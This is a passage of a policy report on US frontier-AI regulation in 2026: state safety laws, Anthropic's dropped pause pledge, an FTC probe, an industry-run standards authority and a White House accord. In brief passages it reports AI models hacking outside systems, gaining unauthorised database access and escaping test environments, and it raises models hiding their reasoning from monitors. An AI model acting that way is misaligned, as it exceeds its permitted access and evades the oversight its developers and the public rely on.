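| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
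| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's main addition is a slightly stricter standard for describing the framework. The New York State Senate's text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires a description only of how it "approaches" them. An attorney general could use New York's wording against a company that gave each topic one vague sentence. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements. The office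 could therefore require companies to describe their safeguards more fully, but it is less clear whether it could make companies improve them.

The New York legislature originally passed a stronger bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

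Illinois went furthest by requiring an independent audit, the first such requirement in an American frontier AI law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the conditions. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the act, the reasons for it and how to improve. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

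The audit tests whether a company has substantially complied with the act, not whether its framework is good enough. Suppose one developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every model for 30 days before release, and another promises to use outside testers "where appropriate". If both allow only 20 days of outside testing, the first has broken its framework and the second probably has not, so an honest auditor would have to give the second developer the better report even though its promise was less cautious.

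Suitable auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expect few at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence. The developer picks its own auditor, whereas most proposals for independent verification organisations would have the state license those organisations.

Anthropic had some influence on the audit rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from the company, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. Because the concerns came from such different groups, the changes could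 as easily reflect practical problems with the first draft as a company's wish for less strict audits.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the safety levels "implicitly" required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

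Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a Frontier Safety Roadmap and rules for publishing Risk Reports, with external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed that it would "no longer abide by" its commitment to pause scaling or delay releases, even if development outpaced its safety measures. The new policy relies more on assessment and disclosure than the old one, which required the company to stop under a stated condition.

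Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could lead to "a world that is less safe" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for, and it blamed a lack of effective regulation. One executive thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

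The argument is coherent, but a company with rivals can use it to justify abandoning almost any burdensome precaution. It also assumes that Anthropic does more for safety by staying at the frontier than it would by pausing, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that if Anthropic could not keep such a commitment, no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

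SB 53 would have allowed the change. If the policy had been Anthropic's statutory framework, the company would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it could have cited competition as the justification. The act would not have delayed the change, because a developer can adopt a weaker framework before publishing it. It also would have revealed little, since Anthropic announced the new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect. The rule would be more useful against a company that tried to make such a change quietly.

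Even SB 53's rule on changes may not have applied to the policy, because the rule covers only the framework that the act requires, and Anthropic (2026) calls the policy its "voluntary framework". A developer could therefore keep ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and modest ones in the document that the attorney general can enforce. The act's ban on misleading statements is broader, because it covers what a developer says in any document about its management of catastrophic risk. If a company kept advertising a pause commitment that it had secretly abandoned, California might have a case against it.

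Anthropic has continued to revise the policy in public and lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which took effect between 2 April and 26 May 2026. Each of these comes with a redline, a copy that marks the changes. Version 3.0, the most important revision, has no redline, so readers had to compare it with the old text themselves. SB 53 does not require redlines, but requiring them would be a small addition to the law and would make weakened wording much easier to find.

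Anthropic's explanation also points to a limit of these laws. A company that fears losing a race needs assurance that its competitors will have to take the same precautions. SB 53 holds each developer to its own framework, so a developer that promises to pause gets no assurance that anyone else will. A common minimum standard would address the problem, but the legislature would have to decide what to require.

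### The first year of SB 53

The case for starting without a common minimum is that legislators do not yet know enough to set one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group prepared for the governor, called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defended SB 53 on the grounds that acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by having companies design and disclose their precautions and giving public bodies a way to check them.

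A year after the law passed, some risks were no longer hypothetical, as models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Singer and colleagues concluded that California still needed a stronger system for evaluating models and better reporting of serious incidents to government, the two parts of the law meant to provide verification. They also concluded that the state needed a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

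The gap in SB 53's incident reporting was already visible by September. The law did not cover the OpenAI hack that summer, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The omission comes from how the law defines a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception materially increases such a risk. A model can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions.

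The public also has little information about the incidents that do qualify. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law. The office must begin publishing anonymised, aggregated figures on 1 January 2027, which leaves the public without an official count during the law's first year. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report frankly, but it makes it hard for anyone outside government to judge whether the companies deserve to be trusted.

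Three people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves and says all three finished their work on it beforehand. The moves show how few people have the relevant expertise and how easily they move between the companies and those who assess them, but they do not discredit the report's findings.

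### Borrowed expertise or self-written law

On the favourable reading, these laws let the state make use of what developers know and it does not. A developer knows which tests its models can cheat on and where its security is weak, and it can update a framework faster than a legislature can amend a statute. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws also hold developers to their safety commitments. If a company does not run an evaluation it promised, the attorney general has to prove only that it made the promise and broke it, and no longer has to prove that the evaluation was a good idea.

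The history of SB 53 gives this reading some support. A bill analysis by the California Legislature names three advocacy groups as sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The legislature found that the main developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. It had clear authority to act and held hearings first. Large companies carry most of the burden, whereas Stigler's theory would predict the opposite if they had wanted the law to keep out small competitors.

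On a less favourable reading, companies set the agenda for these laws before any legislator wrote a bill, then lobbied over the details. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions. Governor Newsom had already vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047.

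The penalty also encourages companies to write vague frameworks. Each specific promise gives a company another way to break the law, so a cautious company lawyer will prefer phrases like "we aim to" and "where appropriate". Because the penalty is capped at $1 million, it gives companies with billions in revenue only a weak incentive to be vague or to comply. Raising the penalty alone would strengthen both incentives. A state that wanted precise promises would need to require precision directly, as New York has begun to do, or set some of the frameworks' content itself.

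The laws look more like useful regulation that industry has weakened than like regulation that serves industry, though neither reading fits all the evidence. Before 2026 a developer faced no penalty under these laws for breaking its own framework, and now it does, which is a gain for the public, even if a small one. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would be weak capture at most, and the remedy would be to repair the laws. The argument for strong capture would be more persuasive if companies used these laws to block stricter ones, or if Congress replaced them with something weaker. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

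Ordinary people have almost no remedy under any of the three laws. In California, they can report a critical safety incident, but only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its framework. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits. If an attorney general accepts a vague framework, nobody else can use these laws to challenge it in court.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

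The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can hold companies to their public statements without a special AI law because it has authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. In a deception case, it generally has to show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that this mattered to their decisions. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* describes an earlier FTC demand for OpenAI's advertisements, its public statements about its products' risks, and any research on how consumers understood those products. Investigators could then compare what the company said with what it knew and did.

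The latest inquiry, by the FTC into OpenAI and Anthropic, began in summer 2026. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported it on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, more than 50 pages long. The documents it demanded included those on incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

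On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them. Anthropic was presenting its planned stock market listing to investors that day, and it warned them that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

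An FTC deception claim can cover voluntary policies that state law might miss, but it works badly for a promise that a company openly withdraws. If Anthropic had trained a model in breach of its pause commitment while still publishing that commitment, the FTC could have argued that the company had deceived its customers. That argument became much weaker for anything Anthropic did after announcing that the commitment no longer applied. The agency would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and many people choose a chatbot without reading its developer's policy on training. Companies can reduce their exposure by promising less, just as they can under SB 53.

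An investigation can also change a company's conduct before any court has ruled. If Anthropic redesigned a model to satisfy the FTC, the public might never learn what the agency had asked for or whether the change made the model safer. SB 53, by contrast, requires a company to publish and explain material changes to its framework. Anthropic can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, and the agency needs a court order to enforce one. But consumers and rival developers have no comparable way to contest an informal understanding between Anthropic and the FTC.

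The FTC's independence is also a concern. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new body that has announced its own requirement for AI companies to report and fix incidents. Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue, and Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to support this. Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing the inquiry that way, and the serious incidents at both companies gave the FTC a legitimate reason to investigate. Whether the FTC treats comparable statements by other developers the same way will be a clearer test.

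## The plan for an industry-run standards authority for frontier AI

The state laws hold each developer to its own safety framework and set no common standard. By September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write one. They borrowed the design from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. But FINRA works under a federal agency that must approve its rules, and the companies' plan includes no such supervisor.

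### How the plan lost its supervisor

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, dates his own proposal for a federally supervised AI body to April 2026 and notes that Google adopted the structure in June. The idea became prominent on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US standards body with federal oversight. As set out by Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, it would work like this:

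1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whether it is American or foreign, open or closed.
2. Developers voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, tests for cyber and biological dangers, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards.
3. Once the tests prove reliable, a model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
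4. If the dangers grow, the body can tighten its requirements and even coordinate a slowdown among developers.

The body would at first design its tests with the developers and later write secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis expected its funding to "likely mostly come from industry". He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted most of its board members to be independent and hoped it would be running before the end of the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called instead for a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block unsafe models. Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outside testing before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

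The companies had a commercial reason to want settled rules. In June the government had used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model to partners the government had vetted. A regulator with published tests would protect developers from such ad hoc decisions. That protection is reasonable to want, but a regulator could provide it and still set tests that are too easy.

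Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The story, which Claims Journal republished as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relied on unnamed sources, who said President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. The plan would have given both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. It remained unclear how the SEC would supervise AI companies and who would pay.

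By August officials were circulating a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for the most advanced developers, two people who had seen it told The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Trump had signed a separate order on 2 June, which did not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

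The August draft divided the White House. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, compared a government regulator to a vehicle licensing office where models would queue for approval. He preferred voluntary labels, like the Motion Picture Association's age ratings for films, and praised the association's standards for preventing more intrusive government intervention. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed the proposed regulator with Trump by telephone in the week of 17 August. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that he raised concerns about it. *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构* (张) relays a fuller account from Business Insider's sources, who differed in emphasis. One said that Zuckerberg clearly opposed the regulator. Another said that Trump had placed the call, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change course but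 advised him to appoint people who shared his own views on AI.

The order then stalled. The call may have contributed, but the proposal was still under discussion afterwards, and Sacks had been arguing against a regulator for months. The companies that publicly favoured federal oversight did not get it. These events don't fit well with the usual account of capture, in which an industry acts together to escape regulation. Some large developers wanted a supervised body, while Zuckerberg raised his concerns in a private call and Sacks argued for a voluntary alternative on a podcast.

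### What the companies confirmed and what they left open

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing a joint standards body before Amodei called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed part of this, saying it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

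The rest of what is known comes from people who would not give their names. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that a working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The authority would reportedly set standards for three things:

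- testing models before release
- reporting safety incidents
- certifying outside auditors

Each of these would fill a gap in the state laws. California requires a developer to describe its tests but does not specify which tests to run. Illinois requires audits from 2028, but few qualified auditors are available. A good list of certified auditors would help Illinois, but if the companies that need an audit also control who qualifies as an auditor, they can exclude the strictest candidates.

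The reports do not say what the authority could do to a member that failed a test or hid an incident. They also leave open who would sit on the board, how the founders would share the costs, whether other developers could join on equal terms, and whether the authority would publish its findings. The authority was still a plan when these reports appeared in late September 2026.

### FINRA's powers and the SEC's control over them

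FINRA is a private non-profit funded by fees from its members. It oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer's opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Since 1983 Congress has generally required firms that trade securities for the public to join such a body, so a broker that dislikes a FINRA rule cannot resign and keep trading.

FINRA cannot change its rules alone either. It files each proposed change with the SEC, which publishes it, takes public comments and checks it against securities law. The statute, which Thomas quotes, also lets the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing rules. If FINRA wanted to relax its limits on risky advice to pensioners, for example, the SEC, a public agency, would have to approve the change, and a pensioners' group could object first.

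Discipline follows a similar path. Suppose FINRA accuses a broker of trading a customer's shares too often in order to earn commissions. A hearing panel decides the case, and the broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who come from outside the industry, and 10 industry governors.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The three companies' plan, as reported |
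|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary at first; passing the tests later becomes a condition of US release | No legal duty to join |
| Approval of rules | SEC | Federal oversight, without details | No government approval |
| Board | Majority of public governors | Majority of independent members | Not public |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Barring a model from the US market, in the compulsory stage | Not settled |
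| Outside appeal | SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | None reported |

The authority would therefore be private, like FINRA, but lack the public powers that make FINRA effective. A developer that expected to fail a test could stay out. Even a founding member could leave when a standard became burdensome, much as Anthropic gave up its own commitment when competition made it hard to keep.

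Thomas argues that an industry body left alone will do best by writing one acceptable set of rules and then stopping. He would let the supervising agency demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body's rule was inadequate. If models began to conceal their reasoning from the people monitoring them, for example, the agency could give the body six months to produce a test for this. Developers would then have reason to write a workable test before officials wrote one. The three companies' authority would face no such deadline.

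The authority's standards could still become legally enforceable without government approval. If a developer promised to follow them in the framework that California's SB 53 requires, the act would hold it to that promise. This would give California something to enforce if the standards were strict, but weak standards would help a developer make a weak promise look respectable.

### The constitutional limit on private rule-makers

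American constitutional law limits Congress's ability to give such powers to a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private parties may help the government regulate, but they may not exercise government power over others unless a government official is in control.

The classic case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had allowed the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, in agreement with representatives of more than half of the miners, to set maximum working hours for every mine. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the rule-makers could have interests opposed to those of the competitors they bound. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers could propose minimum coal prices, but a federal commission could approve,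 reject or change them.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit applied the same reasoning to FINRA in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA was trying to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through an accelerated procedure. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion would probably have closed the firm before the SEC could review the case. The court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had had the chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary, and it let the disciplinary case continue and left FINRA's other powers unchanged. According to the Washington Examiner article, FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge.

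In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the Constitution allowed a federal agency to use a private non-profit's estimates, because the non-profit only advised and the agency made the decision. The Federal Communications Commission charges telephone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, and it sets the charge using the non-profit's estimates of how much money the programme will need.

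None of this stops Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from founding a voluntary authority, since companies need no government power to agree to test their own products. The doctrine would matter at the compulsory stage of Hassabis's proposal. If a private body could refuse a model entry to the American market, the developer might argue that the refusal resembled Alpine's expulsion, because it would harm the company before any government official had reviewed it. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a federal agency review a refusal before it took effect, though it would need a way to keep a dangerous model off the market during the review.

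The doctrine protects companies from private rules that burden them, so a developer facing an unfair test could go to court. But someone who feared that the test was too lenient would struggle to show that a private body had exercised any power over them. The antitrust remedy in *Allied Tube* left a similar gap because it depended on a competitor having been injured. A supervisor that checks only whether private rules are fair to members would satisfy the courts but could still miss capture.

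### Competing verifiers under state licence

Another design gives the private role to several competing organisations. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call it a regulatory market. The government sets a required outcome, such as a limit on how often a system may cause a certain kind of accident. It then licenses private regulators, and each developer must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the outcome, and the government measures whether they reach it.

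Hadfield and Clark recognise that a company could capture the private regulator it pays. To prevent this, they propose that the government check results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target. This requires measurable outcomes. A state could count collisions by delivery drones, but it could not wait for several AI-assisted biological attacks to find out which regulator had been too lenient. For rare disasters, the government would have to judge the quality of the tests, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from private regulators.

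Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has proposed a version that he calls private governance. Developers would choose whether to join, and those that met a licensed verifier's standards would gain some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Ball is wary of concentrating power in a single regulator, which could serve political or industry interests. But competing verifiers might attract clients by being lenient. To discourage this, he proposes that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, which would also end its clients' legal protection. That could work when verifiers are small and replaceable, but a state might hesitate to revoke the licence of one that had certified the three largest developers, because all three would lose protection at once.

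AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main ways American legislators have taken up these independent verification organisations. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. Connecticut enacted a pilot under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certification will help a company in court without shielding it entirely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model, and a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

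The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these schemes. A verifier that earns $5 million a year from a developer, for example, may lose the contract to a rival known to be more lenient if it fails the developer's next model. If it passes a dangerous model, strangers suffer most of the harm, and it may keep its client for years before anyone notices. The risk of losing a state licence makes passing a dangerous model less attractive, but only if the state is likely to catch the mistake. The Standards Authority's certified auditors would face the same temptation, with no state to revoke their certificates.

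The Institute for Law & AI essay would require developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk also has money at stake. Say an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year. Its expected loss is:

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million a year

If better security would halve that chance, the insurer would save an average of $5 million a year. It could require the security as a condition of cover or offer a discount for it. An insurer that ignored dangers to win clients would have to pay the resulting claims, whereas a verifier that did the same might only collect more fees.

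This improves the incentives considerably for moderate harms, but less for the catastrophes that worry frontier developers most. The insurer in the example loses $1 billion whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. It also has few past claims to help it estimate the 1%. Insurance also depends on liability, so a law that shielded certified developers from lawsuits would leave the insurer with less to pay and less reason to inspect. A state would therefore have to weigh rewarding certification with immunity against using insurance to police risk, because each weakens the other.

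### Speed, expertise and a stalled legislature

Supporters of self-regulation begin with the difficulties government would face. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. Tests also go out of date quickly, and Hassabis would revise them perhaps every quarter, far faster than ordinary federal rulemaking allows. Developers know where their own models are likely to fail. They also have a reason to want their rivals tested, so each might press the authority to investigate the others.

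Thomas also argues that a private board could protect safety rules from partisan swings better than an agency could, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The treatment of Anthropic's models in June illustrates this worry. If nobody in government could remove its members, a private board could resist a president who wanted a test relaxed for a favoured company, but a newly elected government would find it just as hard to correct the board's mistakes.

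These arguments make a good case for industry money and technical staff, but a much weaker one for having no supervisor. FINRA has both industry money and a supervisor, and so would the authority Thomas proposes. Political deadlock is the only reason to favour the unsupervised version that the companies are now planning. If Congress will not act and the executive order has stalled, a voluntary authority could at least develop tests and gather experience. Hoefer makes a similar point about FINRA's history, in which brokers began to regulate themselves long before membership became compulsory. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly argued for accepting an offer that AI executives made to heads of government in June, but also for involving government and civil society and making the results enforceable.

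Thomas suggests that the president could also begin without Congress by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can protect such agreements from antitrust suits. The developers would submit their testing guidelines to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and federal agencies would buy only from companies that followed the approved guidelines. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also treats CAISI, which already tests some models before release, as something to build on.

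A more open forum was also available. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academics and civil society to join new work on frontier AI at INCITS, the accredited committee to which NIST plans to send its drafts. That route is slower, and a consensus committee does not run tests or hire investigators. But the three companies could have the authority run tests that an open committee has written. If they prefer to write the tests themselves, they should give the public a better reason than speed.

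### Entry barriers, antitrust and the example of finance

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with the founders and so has its own interest, but the plan's structure gives his complaint some weight, because whoever sets the threshold for a frontier model decides which companies bear the cost of testing. Hassabis would let the standards body set the threshold, while Thomas would give that power to the supervisor because established companies could choose a threshold that suits them.

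A company that keeps its model's weights private can withdraw a faulty model or monitor how customers use it. Some developers publish their weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of the model, and nobody can recall them after that. A standard that required monitoring after release would apply to every developer, but an open model could not meet it. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, since a dangerous capability in an open model is permanent. But the founders all sell access to closed models and would gain from the rule even if the danger were slight. Outsiders could more easily tell whether safety or commercial interest was behind the rule if the authority published its evidence and open-model developers had real votes. Hassabis proposed open-source representatives for the board, but it is unclear whether the companies have kept that idea.

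Public rule-writing can create the same barrier for smaller companies. In August the White House went through a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports the complaint that officials might be quietly deciding who got a head start. Whether government or industry writes the tests, smaller companies need to see them and have time to prepare.

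Antitrust law gives excluded rivals some protection, but it also threatens the authority's most useful function. If cloud companies refused to host models that had not passed the founders' test, and the test unfairly kept out a competitor, the case would resemble *Allied Tube*. An agreement to slow down is even riskier, because competitors who jointly delay their products restrict supply, whatever their motive. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. Without an exemption, company lawyers may advise the authority to avoid anything that looks like a joint delay.

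A 2004 federal law partly shields standards bodies from antitrust liability. Courts must weigh the benefits of their work as well as the harm to competition, and a body that notifies the government in advance is liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. The law covers only bodies whose procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals, much as Circular A-119 requires. It does not protect the companies that take part. If the authority wanted this protection, it would have a practical reason to admit outsiders.

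Finance also shows how a self-regulator can fail to police its own members. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, oversaw the dealers who traded shares on the Nasdaq market. In the early 1990s, many of those dealers followed an unwritten convention of quoting prices in quarters of a dollar rather than eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The practice profited the association's most influential members, and in 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police them adequately and made it strengthen its independence and surveillance. Investors got relief because a public agency could investigate the regulator as well as the dealers. The Standards Authority would also have influential members with a financial interest in what it polices, but nobody would have the power to investigate it in this way.

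Bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies for their ratings, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this to AI developers paying for their own evaluations. It also warns that a majority of public governors may not be enough, because independent board members can later acquire conflicts of interest.

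The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that companies pay for shared testing equipment, while only neutral, non-industry funds pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further and insists that government must ultimately set the standards. It grants that developers should inform the rules but argues that "those who might benefit from weak oversight" cannot write them.

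Even with separate funding, outside evaluators would still depend on developers for access to models. Developers now generally grant that access voluntarily, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time, so a developer that disliked a report could refuse access to the next model. FINRA can demand a broker's records because the broker must be a member to do business. For the Standards Authority to have comparable access, its founders would have to sign contracts that they could not easily leave, and it still could not compel developers that never joined.

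## The White House accord with six AI companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, although the White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place. The signing came days after reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would found a standards body without government oversight. Each company promised to monitor its models and to have an outsider check the monitoring. No statute or regulation backs the accord, but the president signed it, and a government task force has since agreed with the companies on dates for carrying it out.

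### The four commitments

The text takes up a single page, plus a page of signatures. WebIndia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, gives nearly all of it. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then undertakes to put four layers of controls and audits in place:

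1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
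4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's wording on hacking covers break-ins that California's incident-reporting rules can miss. Three signatories had recently disclosed such conduct. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

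The four layers resemble those a listed company uses to check its accounts: managers, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with rules that a separate body, FASB, writes. Under the accord, the company decides what its own controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to catch half of an agent's attempts to leave its test environment. If the monitor catches 55%, an honest auditor would have to report that it is operating as intended.

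The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The accord ends by acknowledging that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and it commits the companies to the four layers whether or not that happens.

### Who drafted the accord and who stayed out

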